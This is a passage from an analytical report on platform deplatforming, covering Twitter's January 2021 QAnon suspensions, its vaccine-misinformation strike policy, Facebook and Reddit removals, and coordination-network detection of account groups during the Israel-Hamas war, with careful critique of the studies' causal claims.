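An agent would first need good evidence of membership. Facebook said it had found no sign in the Proud Boys' and American Guard's posts that they planned violence. It removed the accounts because they belonged to banned organizations, so software that judged only the content of posts could have missed many of them. Links alone are also weak evidence of membership. Language models could read the available material much faster than investigators, but some of the evidence, such as who turns up at a rally, takes months to accumulate and comes from outside the platform. Outsiders still supply some of this evidence. GPAHE (2026), a group that campaigns against extremism, says Meta removed more accounts belonging to Identitarians, a white nationalist movement, after the group reported them.

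The agent would also need a defined organization to investigate, and a viral rumour usually has none behind it. The people who reshare a false story about a polling station have no leaders and may never share anything false again. This method is also too slow, because false stories about the 2020 election spread within hours, while Facebook spent months studying the boogaloo movement.

Removing accounts simultaneously is the easiest part to automate, but a system that suspends each account as soon as its score is high enough removes members one by one, which gives the others time to regroup. The agent would have to leave known members active until it had mapped the whole network. Facebook decided not to wait on 30 May 2020, when it feared armed confrontations at protests. If the map is wrong, acting simultaneously also means that every mistake takes effect at once. If Facebook had suspended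 fifty skinhead accounts and waited a day, the complaints would probably have exposed the error, but the same pause would have warned a real hate group.

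## Twitter's removal of 70,000 accounts in January 2021

On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was confirming his election defeat. Two days later, Twitter banned Trump and began suspending in bulk accounts devoted to QAnon, the baseless belief that he was secretly fighting a ring of satanic child abusers. By 12 January it had suspended more than 70,000 accounts.

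Facebook's operations against hate groups had removed several hundred people at a time, too few to change what circulated on the whole platform. Twitter's removal was large enough to do so. It also gives some evidence on whether other users replace heavy spreaders of false stories who are removed, which simulations have not settled.

### How Twitter chose the accounts

When the removals began, Twitter said it would suspend accounts "solely dedicated" to sharing QAnon content, according to the Associated Press' *Twitter bans Michael Flynn, Sidney Powell in QAnon purge* (2021). Four days later, Twitter (2021) described the suspended accounts in a blog post as "primarily dedicated" to it. Someone who posted about QAnon 60% of the time would be exempt under the first wording but not the second. Neither statement gives a threshold. Accounts that had shared only some QAnon content stayed, but Twitter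 made their posts less visible and stopped recommending them.

Twitter added that many people had each run several of the suspended accounts, so it banned fewer than 70,000 people. Those banned included Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, and Sidney Powell, a lawyer who supported Trump.

The most detailed account of Twitter's methods is *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft memo by the staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack. During the attack, a small policy team looked for violent tweets using only Twitter's search function and took them down by hand. Other staff worked from a list of phrases that included "locked and loaded". If an account used one of these phrases and had recently received a "safety label", such as a strike for abuse, Twitter would suspend it permanently or hide its posts. The staff decided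 that people were using "stand back and stand by", Trump's words to the Proud Boys, in too many different ways for automatic enforcement, and recommended further review of borderline cases.

That exception suggests software acted on at least some of the other phrases by itself. But nothing in the memo links the phrase list to the 70,000 QAnon accounts or shows how Twitter found them. In a letter to Congress that March, Twitter (2021) said only that it used "a combination of machine learning and human review" to assess possible violations.

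The speed of the removals does not show whether people or software made most of the decisions. If a reviewer needed five minutes per account, checking 70,000 would take about 5,800 hours, or roughly 180 people working eight hours a day for four days. A large company could have managed this, but it could also have relied mostly on software. Nothing in these reports suggests that an autonomous agent was involved. People chose QAnon as the target, wrote the rule and argued over the prominent cases. In two successive memos on Trump's account, staff reached opposite conclusions before Twitter banned him.

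It is also unclear whether Twitter used links between accounts to find more accounts to remove. Graphika, a company that maps online networks, found that the removed accounts were highly interconnected. Twitter could have used those links, but QAnon supporters followed one another anyway, so a search based only on their posts would also have found a highly interconnected group.

### What it did to the QAnon network

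Graphika had mapped 13,856 highly connected accounts that engaged with QAnon hashtags in spring 2020. By 21 January 2021, 8,859 of them (64%) were inactive. Some of these people may have closed their own accounts or lost them in earlier removals, but Graphika believes Twitter removed the vast majority in January. The most connected accounts were producing 70% to 80% less content by the time Twitter announced the suspensions.

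Many of the removed accounts had connected groups of QAnon supporters, and the remaining network consisted of isolated splinter communities. Targeted immunization aims for this kind of fragmentation, and Twitter apparently achieved it by choosing accounts for what they posted, without having to calculate which accounts connected the network.

An earlier removal had much less effect. Twitter removed more than 7,000 QAnon accounts in July 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter blocks 70,000 QAnon accounts after U.S. Capitol riot* (2021), but in October Graphika found that 85% to 95% of the core network was still active. Supporters had learned to swap letters and numbers in their hashtags and to talk about protecting children instead of satanic rings. Each such change makes a list of phrases less useful for finding QAnon accounts, and the list starts to flag people who really are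 talking about protecting children.

### False stories after the removals

McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) conducted the main study of the effect on false stories, *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*. They followed a panel of more than 500,000 active Twitter users and treated the removals as a natural experiment, an outside event that researchers analyse as if they had arranged it themselves. They found that misinformation fell among both the removed users and their followers. Many other people who had spread misinformation but were not removed then left Twitter.

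Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, report that users shared misinformation in the 2020 election at five times the 2016 rate. In 2016 the rate dropped straight after the vote, but in 2020 it stayed relatively high until 6 January. By then Twitter had already tried a milder measure, a "super-spreader" policy announced on 7 November. In the policy's first week, Twitter reduced the visibility of more than 2,500 accounts that repeatedly posted misleading claims about the election. That may have limited how many people saw such posts, but it evidently did not stop people from sharing them.

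After the removals, sharing of links to false information fell by about 50%, according to David Lazer, one of the researchers, in Northeastern University's *Banning Twitter users reduced misinformation and improved discourse after Jan. 6*.

The removed users shared less misinformation because suspended accounts cannot post. The fall among their followers is more informative. Some decline was expected because followers had lost a source of posts to retweet, but they could have kept sharing as much misinformation as before if other accounts had replaced those posts. Assuming that the removals caused at least part of the fall, other accounts on Twitter did not fully replace them, at least until the data ended in February.

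The departures are harder to judge, because Twitter also lost the lawful posts of the people who left, and those people may have kept spreading false stories elsewhere.

### Why the size of the effect is unknown

McCabe and colleagues say they cannot identify the size of the effect because the removals coincided with the attack on the Capitol and its aftermath. This problem is more serious than an ordinary margin of error, since a larger panel would not have solved it.

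Suppose that a group of followers normally shares 100 false links a day, shares 200 in the excitement around 6 January, and shares 90 a week after the removals. That is 55% below the peak and 10% below the normal level, but neither figure measures the effect of the removals, which depends on how many links the followers would have shared without them. If interest would have faded anyway, the followers might have returned to 100, and the removals prevented 10 links a day. If anger would have kept them at 200, the removals prevented 110. Both are plausible, because interest in news events usually fades, but Twitter's staff were also seeing users plan further armed protests for 17 January.

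Comparing followers of the banned accounts with other users would not fully solve this. The followers were more likely to care about Trump and QAnon, so the attack and the approaching change of president may have affected them differently. Some may have felt ashamed or stopped believing when the promised victory did not come.

Within the same few days, Twitter also banned Trump, tightened its rules on false election claims, kept certain terms out of search and trending topics, and stopped people from replying to, liking or retweeting tweets it had labelled under those rules. Even if researchers could subtract the effect of the attack, they would still have to separate the effect of the 70,000 suspensions from the effects of these other changes. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Twitter's response as a whole reduced misinformation on Twitter, but the 50% figure is not an estimate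 of the effect of the account takedowns alone.

### Did the remaining users become more extreme?

A mass ban could anger people who keep their accounts. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) tested this in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, using a survey of American Twitter users from around the 2020 election. Respondents had given their political views and usernames, so the researchers could collect nearly 2.9 million tweets by 1,778 accounts from 2020 and 2021.

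The researchers measured each user's politics by the news they shared. Every news site has a score, negative if its audience is mostly liberal and positive if it is mostly conservative, and a user's score for the day is the average across the sites they linked to. Extremity is how far this score is from zero. The researchers also paired Twitter users with Reddit accounts that had shared similar news during 2020, because Reddit users saw the same events, but Reddit had no comparable mass ban.

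Leaving out some smaller terms, their model of extremity is:

before 8 January: extremity = baseline + trend × time

from 8 January: extremity = baseline + step + (trend + change in trend) × time

Buntain and Snegovaya report that political extremity on Twitter rose immediately after the bans, then returned to its earlier level within a few weeks. Liberals and conservatives also moved further apart at first, by about the difference between the Washington Post and the more liberal HuffPost. Right after the bans, the most partisan users posted more, but they posted less as time went on. On Reddit, extremity fell immediately and its longer trend did not change significantly.

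The later decline in extremity is better supported than the initial rise. Extremity had been increasing by 0.0175 per unit of time, and the trend then changed by −0.0302, so it turned downward. The reported step is 0.0311, but the published model counts time from the start of the data in January 2020, so the rise on 8 January 2021 is 0.0311 minus 0.0302 multiplied by the time between those dates. The paper says it measures time in days, but the coefficients make sense only for a much longer unit. If that unit is a year, the rise almost disappears, and if it is the full two years, about half remains. If the researchers actually counted from the day of the removals, the whole rise stands, but extremity would have taken years, not weeks, to return to its earlier level.

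The comparison with Reddit is also weaker than it looks. Survey respondents' stated politics predicted the news they shared on Twitter but not the news their Reddit counterparts shared, so the paired users may not have been very alike. Buntain and Snegovaya warn against reading the results as explicitly causal.

The analysis of news sharing is also limited to people who stayed on Twitter. By April 2022, 443 of the 1,778 accounts were inactive, and conservatives were significantly less likely than others to have remained active. The researchers could track news sharing in both years for only 793 accounts. The analysis therefore largely misses the people most affected by the bans, including any whom Twitter suspended.

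Partisanship could have risen briefly even as misinformation fell, because partisan news can be accurate. Graphika similarly found that the most followed QAnon-linked accounts to survive the removal tended to avoid QAnon terms and spent the following days sharing articles from right-wing outlets about Trump's future. These users had become less harmful by Twitter's rules but were still as partisan as before.

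### Parler and the other places to go

Twitter's data cannot show whether banned users took their false stories to other platforms. Buntain and Snegovaya found few signs of migration. In their sample, 16 accounts linked to Gab, BitChute or Parler before the removals and 23 did afterwards. But their count covers only links posted on Twitter, so it misses anyone who left. Graphika saw QAnon accounts share many more links to Parler and Gab on 6 January, two days before the mass suspensions began.

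Parler was a social network popular with far-right users and conspiracy theorists, with around 2.3 million daily users. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January, and it stayed offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) examines where its users went, using records from 112,705 Americans who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company, a market research firm, track their devices. The records cover many sites and include people who only read as well as those who post.

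The researchers compared people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with similar people who had used other fringe sites, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram, but had hardly used Parler. After matching, 996 people remained. The table shows, in percentage points, how the shutdown changed a Parler user's chance of visiting each kind of site on a given day.

| Sites visited | Desktop | Mobile |
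|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 | −17.6 |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 | +15.9 |
| All fringe sites together | no significant change | no significant change |

Parler's users mostly moved to other fringe sites. In the full panel, a larger share of people used fringe sites during the shutdown than before it. The shutdown had no significant effect on Parler users' total use of fringe sites, so much of that increase probably came from other people. Some may have just lost their Twitter accounts, but many could have been curious after weeks of news coverage. The study measured visits, not what people read or posted, so it cannot show whether the same amount of false content reached them.

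This result does not apply directly to Twitter. When a whole platform goes offline, leaders and followers lose it together, and everyone who wants such a network has to find another one. Parler's users had also already chosen a site with loose rules, and several close substitutes were available. When Twitter suspends an account, most of its followers can still use Twitter for the friends, sports and news that brought them there, so they have to decide whether following one person is worth the trouble of joining another site. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also say that bans on individuals may have different effects.

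The Parler study is therefore a better guide to what the most committed banned users did than to what their audiences did. Some banned users did rebuild elsewhere. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) identifies verified users of Gettr, another alternative network, whose Twitter accounts under the same name had been suspended. Horta Ribeiro told Miller and Hendrix that increased sharing on other platforms may have made up for the reduction on Twitter. Nobody has measured both the increase and the reduction for the 70,000 accounts.

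A smaller audience does not always mean less harm. After Reddit restricted a large pro-Trump community, users moved to a separate site, TheDonald.win. According to the congressional staff's memo, users there shared maps of the Capitol's tunnels and discussed building the gallows that stood outside the building on 6 January. A false story may reach fewer people on such a site, but they are more likely to act on it, and the site's owners may be less willing or able to remove threats.

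### Errors nobody counted

Neither the studies nor the congressional inquiry includes an audit of wrongful removals, such as the sample checks that Facebook ran on DEC. If 98% of Twitter's removals were correct, 1,400 accounts were removed by mistake, and if 90% were correct, 7,000 were. The published results are consistent with either rate, as are those on Facebook's removals of hate-group leaders.

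There are reasons to expect that Twitter removed some accounts by mistake. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* notes that Facebook's rules against whole movements were more likely to produce false positives than rules about single posts, and Twitter's QAnon rule also required judging a whole account. Graphika found that the removals greatly affected both core QAnon believers and Trump supporters who engaged with QAnon content. The latter group may have included both people dedicated mainly to QAnon and ordinary supporters who used its hashtags. The removals also affected Japanese accounts, and 45% of those on Graphika's map were inactive. Reviewing these accounts properly would have required people who read Japanese and knew the local version of the theory.

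The phrase lists carried a similar risk. Del Harvey, a senior Twitter executive, had argued before the attack that "locked and loaded" could refer to defending one's home. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, points out that "kraken", which Twitter treated as a slogan of people who denied the election result, is also the name of a large cryptocurrency exchange. Requiring a recent safety label as well as a phrase would have spared most people who used such words innocently, but it also meant that any label Twitter had applied by mistake could have more serious consequences.

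Twitter let suspended users appeal, but its letter to Congress does not include how many appealed or how many succeeded. Twitter also told Congress that it did not record the politics of the accounts it acted against. This may have helped keep politics out of individual decisions, but it meant the company could not answer accusations of bias with figures.

Twitter hired outside lawyers to review what it had done before the attack, but members of the policy team never saw the result. Congressional investigators repeatedly asked for any such review and received none. The executive who took charge of Twitter's safety policy later that year told them he had "intentionally tried not to ask questions" about the subject.

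### The accounts that came back

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and asked its users the next month whether to offer suspended accounts a "general amnesty". About 72% of voters said yes, and Fortune (2022) reported that the amnesty would cover everyone who had not broken the law or sent "egregious spam". Twitter then began restoring roughly 62,000 accounts with more than 10,000 followers each, according to the newsletter Platformer, as quoted by 9to5Mac. That figure covers suspensions for any reason, not just the January 2021 removals, and Platformer could not learn whose accounts they were.

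Media Matters, a progressive watchdog, found QAnon supporters among the restored accounts, alongside sellers of digital collectibles and accounts that mainly posted spam. Others returned without relying on Musk's offer. Digital Planet's *Elon Musk's Twitter Buyout Brought Back QAnon Believers, Report Says* describes banned QAnon influencers who had returned, and adds that almost half the accounts discussing QAnon in late October 2022 dated only from April. Some of these could belong to people who had lost earlier accounts, and some to newcomers. It is not known how many of the original 70,000 returned, under their old names or new ones.

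Twitter decided the amnesty by a poll and not by reviewing each case, so it does not show that the original suspensions were wrong. Twitter later said that permanent suspension had been "disproportionate" for breaking several of its rules, but Engadget's *Twitter reinstates accounts of some suspended journalists and Mastodon* notes that it did not say which rules. The returns could have been a second natural experiment, showing whether misinformation rises when banned accounts come back. According to Northeastern University, reports suggest that misinformation increased after Musk's takeover. But Musk had also dissolved the trust and safety team, so the restored accounts' share of the increase is as hard to isolate as the effect of removing them had been.

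## Twitter's strikes against vaccine misinformation, 2020 to 2022

Unlike the mass removal of January 2021, which took a few days, Twitter's campaign against vaccine misinformation lasted almost two years. That was long enough to see whether other accounts replace those a platform removes.

### From deleting posts to counting strikes

On 16 December 2020, Twitter announced that it would make users delete the most harmful false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. These included claims that vaccines were a way to harm or control people, according to DW's *Twitter to remove vaccine conspiracy tweets* (2020). Twitter began enforcing the policy on 21 December, using "a combination of technology and human review".

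On 1 March 2021, Twitter's *Updates to our work on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (2021) added warning labels for less harmful claims and a system of strikes for repeat offenders:

| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 or 3 | 12-hour lock |
| 4 | 7-day lock |
| 5 or more | Permanent suspension |

Twitter staff applied the first labels, and their decisions then helped software find similar posts, starting with those in English. Twitter gave accounts strikes for what they had posted, not for their links to other accounts, and users could appeal. Twitter stopped enforcing the policy on 23 November 2022.

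Campaigners told the BBC that success would depend on how strictly Twitter enforced the rules (*Anti-Covid vaccine tweets face five-strikes ban policy*). By March 2021, Twitter had removed only about 8,400 tweets under all its COVID-19 rules. It had also "challenged" 11.5 million accounts, but did not explain in its announcement what that involved.

### Which accounts to count

In *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) analysed over 400 million tweets about vaccines, posted by about 6.7 million accounts between February 2020 and December 2022. They linked accounts that had retweeted one another and used an algorithm to divide the network into 25 communities. Six were sceptical of vaccines, while others promoted them or had formed around American politics.

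The researchers trained a forecasting model on each community's tweets from before a policy began, then compared its predictions with what the community posted afterwards. They also checked whether a similar pro-vaccine community had departed from its own forecast in the same way, for example by comparing Canadian sceptics with Canadians who promoted vaccines. News about vaccines should affect both groups, so a change among the sceptics alone would suggest that the policy caused it.

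One community contained the most prominent American sceptics, including half of the "Disinformation Dozen", twelve accounts that a campaign group had named as major sources of vaccine misinformation. Its share of vaccine tweets was well below the forecast while Twitter was only deleting posts, and somewhat below it under the strikes. Twitter therefore appeared to succeed in this community, but every other sceptical community posted a larger share than forecast under the strikes.

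The study reports these changes as odds ratios, where 1 means no change. For a community expected to post 10% of the tweets, a ratio of 0.78 would mean that it posted about 8%, and a ratio of 5.31 about 37%.

| Sceptical community | Odds ratio under the five-strikes policy |
|---|---|
| Prominent US sceptics | 0.78 |
| News sources | 1.56 |
| Anti-globalists | 2.99 |
| Doctors | 4.93 |
| Canada | 5.31 |

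Together, the sceptical communities posted about 25% of the sampled tweets before the policies and about 60% by the end of 2022, but their share could have risen without them posting more. If sceptics post 250 of every 1,000 tweets at first, they could reach 60% either by posting 4.5 times as much while everyone else posts the same amount, or by still posting 250 while everyone else's tweets fall from 750 to 167. The second case is partly plausible, because many people who had promoted vaccines probably lost interest once they and their families had been vaccinated.

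The average sceptical tweet also received about 2.5 times as many retweets per follower, up from roughly one per 500 followers to one per 200. This rise is hard to interpret because the researchers added 1 to the counts so that tweets with no retweets would not score zero. A tweet that nobody retweets, from an account with 99 followers, therefore scores one per 100. A tweet from an account with 99,999 followers would need 999 retweets to score the same. If Twitter suspended large accounts and small new ones replaced them, the average could rise even if people retweeted no more than before. However, Broniatowski and colleagues found that lost followers did not fully explain a similar rise in right-wing political communities.

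The websites the sceptics linked to also got slightly worse under the strikes. The largest drop in quality was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, among the prominent US sceptics.

To separate the effect of suspending accounts from that of deleting posts, the researchers compared each community's activity with Twitter's total suspensions and deletions in the previous month. They concluded that deleting posts had limited effect and that suspensions appeared counterproductive. But the totals cover the whole platform, so they don't show which communities lost accounts. Twitter may also have suspended more accounts when misinformation was already rising, and using the previous month's totals only partly corrects for this.

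### Growth next to the accounts removed in January 2021

The same data cover a longer period after the 70,000 suspensions of January 2021. Trump's account belonged to a community of right-wing leaders, whose share of vaccine tweets dropped sharply after the removals (odds ratio 0.14) and stayed low under the strike policy (0.36). Two neighbouring communities grew, with odds ratios under the policy of 3.58 for right-wing influencers and 2.74 for right-wing commentators. In all three communities, retweets per follower rose and the quality of sources fell.

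This seems to contradict McCabe and colleagues, who found that misinformation fell after the removals, but the studies' different dates explain much of the conflict. McCabe and colleagues' data end in February 2021, and the newer study also found some improvement between late December and the end of that month. Prominent sceptics, sceptical news sources and anti-globalists all posted a smaller share of misinformation than forecast, and the Canadian, British and doctors' communities linked to better sources than expected from their pro-vaccine counterparts. *Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout* likewise credits platform policies with shrinking the anti-vaccine community on Twitter. The large increases among influencers and commentators occurred in a period that began seven weeks after the removals and lasted until November 2022.

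The studies also counted different things. McCabe and colleagues tracked false stories shared by a panel of users, which were often about the election. Broniatowski and colleagues counted only tweets about vaccines, but from anyone who posted them, including people who joined Twitter later. Both findings could be right if the removals reduced false stories about the election for a few weeks but had little effect on the argument over vaccines, which grew during the following year.

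Neither study followed the banned accounts' audience into 2022, so it is unclear whether that audience moved to the influencers. The influencers could have gained their share from entirely different people.

### Did vaccine mandates drive the increase?

When Twitter introduced the strikes, most people could not yet get a vaccine. Over the next 21 months, governments and employers began to require vaccination, and new variants infected vaccinated people. In early 2022, Canadian truckers blocked central Ottawa to protest against vaccine mandates. These events would have given sceptics more to say even if Twitter had never suspended anyone.

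Broniatowski and colleagues consider it highly implausible that such an event explains their results. They argue that it would have to coincide with Twitter's policy, affect sceptics much more than vaccine supporters, and outweigh any benefit of the policy for nearly two years. This is a good argument against a single news story as the cause, but a much weaker one against vaccine mandates. The study averages the whole period of the strikes, so mandates could have affected the results even if they began after the policy did. Mandates also affected the two sides differently, since a person who wants the vaccine loses little when it becomes compulsory. The forecasts could not account for this because the model was trained on tweets posted before March 2021.

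There is some direct evidence that mandates became a bigger subject. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) found that the odds of a post on an anti-vaccine page being about school mandates were twice the forecast. Moderation could also have contributed, because Facebook banned false claims about vaccines but not opposition to mandates, which gave users a reason to change the subject.

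On Twitter, sceptics increasingly wrote about civil liberties, morality and politics. The researchers suggest that this may be reactance, the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom, but they call the evidence tentative. The study would put a tweet about freedom in the same category whether its writer was angry about a suspended account or about losing a job over a vaccine.

As with the January 2021 removals, nobody knows what would have happened without the policy, so the policy could have held the sceptics' share down or pushed it up. The researchers report associations and do not claim that the policy caused the increases. But they treat a rise relative to pro-vaccine communities as clear evidence that the policy failed, which is too strong if mandates gave only the sceptics more to talk about.

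The 60% also includes every tweet about vaccines by these communities, whether true or false. Much of the growth may have been lawful argument about mandates. The sceptical communities and the American political right often retweeted each other, so an agent that followed retweets from a suspended sceptic would soon reach ordinary conservatives. Extending the takedowns to the communities that grew could therefore have suspended many accounts that weren't spreading misinformation.

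### Why an open network might be harder to control

Broniatowski and colleagues explain their results with a theory of how platforms are built, which Broniatowski and Moses had developed for engineered systems in *Measuring Flexibility, Descriptive Complexity, and Rework Potential in Generic System Architectures*. That paper defines flexibility as the ease with which a system's structure can change. On a flexible platform, users can find a new route to banned content when the old one disappears.

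The least flexible structure is a tree, like a company's organisation chart, where a message between two departments has to pass through a shared boss. A layered hierarchy is more flexible because a unit can connect to several units on the level above and to others on its own level. A network without levels, where anyone can connect to anyone, is more flexible still. The researchers compare Reddit to a tree, Facebook to a layered hierarchy and Twitter to an open network, so they expect takedowns to work best on Reddit and worst on Twitter.

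Takedowns are less effective when people can hear a claim from several accounts. If a platform removes a random half of the accounts sharing a claim, someone who could hear it from only one of them still has a 50% chance of hearing it, while someone who could hear it from five has a 97% chance.

Targeted immunization would remove the accounts with the most links. In epidemic theory, this easily breaks up a scale-free network. Broniatowski and colleagues describe Twitter as roughly scale-free but think this structure helps vaccine sceptics. The conclusions differ because the epidemic calculation keeps the remaining links fixed, whereas Twitter users can start retweeting someone new as soon as a favourite account disappears.

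A weakness of the theory is that its results depend on how researchers draw the network. *Flexibility Multipliers* (2016) found the expected pattern in diagrams of how control passes through a system, but the opposite in diagrams of how its parts depend on one another. Researchers could draw a platform either way.

### Facebook's vaccine removals

According to the theory, Facebook should be easier to control than Twitter, but still not easy. In December 2020, Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and accounts that repeatedly made them. The 2023 study followed 206 anti-vaccine and 110 pro-vaccine pages and groups that existed in November 2020. By the end of February 2022, 65 of the anti-vaccine and 15 of the pro-vaccine ones were gone. Facebook may have removed some of those 15 by mistake, but owners can also close their own pages.

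Posts fell to about half the forecast on the anti-vaccine pages and about a third in the groups. Engagement (total likes, comments, shares and other reactions) did not clearly fall. In the groups it was 33% higher than forecast, though not significantly higher than expected from the change in pro-vaccine groups. On the pages it fell by an estimated 27%, but the margin of error ran from a 72% fall to a 90% rise, so a large benefit remains possible.

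The researchers also saw people work around the removals. Before the policy, many anti-vaccine pages and groups posted the same link within 33 seconds of one another. Facebook's removals split this network into separate pieces, but new groups then reconnected them. Links to the video sites BitChute and Rumble and the social network Gab became about three times as common, a sign that activity was being displaced to other platforms.

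These results fit the theory's ranking of Facebook above Twitter, because anti-vaccine posts fell on Facebook while the sceptical share rose on Twitter. But the Facebook researchers counted posts only in pages and groups they had listed before the policy, so they missed any new page that replaced a banned one, whereas the Twitter study included new accounts. This difference alone could make Facebook look more successful. In a second set of anti-vaccine groups, which the Facebook researchers identified in July 2021, engagement was close to its level before the policy.

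### Reddit's bans on whole forums

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators. When Reddit bans a forum, its members usually keep their accounts. In 2015 it banned one forum that mocked fat people and another that was racist against Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two forums' members with similar users of other forums. The gap in hate speech between the two sets of users shrank by 91% for the first forum and 81% for the second. Members tried to regroup in new forums, but within weeks Reddit had banned these or they had died out. Hate speech did not rise significantly in the existing forums that members moved to.

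Part of this fall was automatic, because people could no longer post where they had used the most hate speech. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) avoided this problem in studying Reddit's June 2020 ban of about 2,000 forums by counting only comments elsewhere on Reddit. In those comments, the banned forums' users posted about 20% fewer slurs after the ban, though the most active of them commented 5% to 10% more than before. There was no sign that users had rebuilt the banned forums elsewhere on Reddit, consistent with the theory's prediction for a tree.

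Results for the 2020 ban also depend on which users are studied. Di Lizia and Shevchenko included anyone who had commented in a banned forum at least once between January and March, and found that these users were no more likely than others to leave Reddit. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had commented in one of 15 large banned forums every month for four months. Of these regulars, 15.6% left, compared with about 2% of regular users of three mainstream forums. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became over 70% more toxic. The angriest users drew little attention from others.

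Other studies are less favourable to Reddit. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) found that members of the banned fat-shaming forum took more of their hateful behaviour to other forums, although this finding was based on a sample of just 100 unpopular comments. *Make Reddit Great Again* (Trujillo and Cresci, 2022) examined a large pro-Trump forum that Reddit first hid from search results, then restricted and finally banned. These measures greatly reduced the activity of problematic users, but the users became more toxic and the news they shared became less factual. The change in the news they shared is more relevant to misinformation than a fall in slurs.

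Reddit's record therefore gives the theory some support, mainly because banned forums did not regrow there. But three platforms can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess would have a one in six chance of being right. The platforms also removed different things, since Reddit closed hateful forums while Twitter and Facebook tried to suppress claims that people could repeat anywhere.

A platform can also enforce its rules only on its own site. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) describes earlier research in which members of two banned Reddit forums, one for QAnon followers and one for fat-shaming, moved to Voat, a similar site. The QAnon followers were more successful at rebuilding their old connections there, and some later moved on to a third site.

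The Reddit case closest to Twitter's vaccine policy is the ban on r/NoNewNormal, a forum opposed to COVID-19 restrictions. According to Vice, Reddit said it banned the forum because about 80 raids on other communities had come from it in 30 days, not because of misinformation. Many of the targets were forums with more mainstream views on COVID-19, so the argument had spread between forums even though they were separate.

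## Finding accounts through their links: coordinated groups in the Israel-Hamas war

Twitter based its vaccine strikes on what each account had posted. A platform can also look for accounts that behave alike, because one operator may control them all. To find them, researchers build a coordination network, which links accounts whose behaviour is unusually similar. Unlike the follower graph, it can link two people who have never followed or spoken to each other. Software can start from one account known to have spread a false story and use the network to find others that act like it. This can expose a hidden campaign, but it can also link strangers who all answered the same public appeal.

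### How similar behaviour becomes a group

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) mapped the links between accounts using about 4.5 million tweets by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all posted between 7 October and 15 December 2023. The researchers used software to find the coordinated groups and only simulated removing accounts.

The researchers first compared accounts on five kinds of behaviour: whom they retweeted, and which hashtags, links, words and images they posted. For each kind, they gave every pair of accounts a similarity score between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (the same items in the same proportions), counting rare items more than common ones. They then kept only the most similar pairs, about one in every 100,000. Finally, they grouped accounts that these pairs connected, directly or through other accounts, and dropped groups with fewer than six accounts.

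If every word counts equally and nobody repeats one, the score for the words in two people's tweets is:

similarity = words in common ÷ √(first person's words × second person's words)

Suppose a charity's website offers a ready-made eight-word tweet asking the council to keep a library open. Asha and Ben, who have never met, both post it and nothing else. Carla posts it too, but her other tweets contain 24 more words. Someone else pays Dan and Eva to spread a false story about the library. Each writes an eight-word version, and the two share only two words.

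| Pair | Words in common | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Asha and Ben | 8 | 1 |
| Asha and Carla | 8 | 0.5 |
| Dan and Eva | 2 | 0.25 |

With a cut-off of 0.9, the map links Asha to Ben and everyone else who posted little besides the charity's text, but it misses the two paid propagandists. It leaves out Carla only because she also tweets about other things, so people who rarely write their own posts are the most likely to end up in a group.

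Another drawback of keeping a fixed share of the most similar pairs is that some links survive even if nobody has coordinated. The last step can also group accounts that have little in common. If Asha resembles Ben and Ben resembles Farid, all three belong to one group, even if Asha and Farid are very different. In the Israel-Hamas data, nearly every account in the small groups was linked directly to all the others, but the groups of 16 or more accounts were less densely linked.

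### Eleven groups, most of them not known to spread falsehoods

The method found 11 groups with about 540 accounts in total. Eight groups consisted of accounts that retweeted the same people, and three of accounts that had copied the same text. Shared hashtags, URLs and images did not connect any accounts strongly enough to pass the threshold.

| What the group had in common | Misleading posts it amplified |
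|---|---|
| Retweets of accounts associated with Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time | 6 |
| Retweets of DFRAC, an Indian fact-checking organisation | 5 |
| Retweets of SoftWarNews, an anonymous Indonesian news account | 1 |
| Copied text about an explosion at a Gaza hospital | 0 |
| Copied text from a Quaker lobby's ceasefire campaign | 0 |
| Copied appeal for satellite internet in Gaza | 0 |
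| Retweets of the Ahmadiyya Muslim community | 0 |
| Retweets of Tanzeem-e-Islami, a Pakistani Islamic organisation | 0 |
| Retweets of Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist organisation | 0 |
| Retweets of critics of Iran's government | 0 |
| Retweets of right-wing American commentators | 0 |

Several of these groups seem to have been ordinary campaigners. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, the Quakers' lobbying organisation, had openly launched the ceasefire campaign on its website and Twitter account. The appeal for internet access responded to a real communications blackout. Nearly all the accounts that the Ahmadiyya group retweeted most often belonged to that community, whose members had an obvious reason to share its messages about peace.

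Elmas and colleagues suggest that retweet bots may have joined the Quaker campaign, because its members retweeted heavily but, with one exception, wrote no other tweets of their own. This evidence is weak because the method tends to select such accounts, as it did with Asha and Ben. The data also included only tweets that mentioned both sides of the conflict, so the members could have written about many other subjects.

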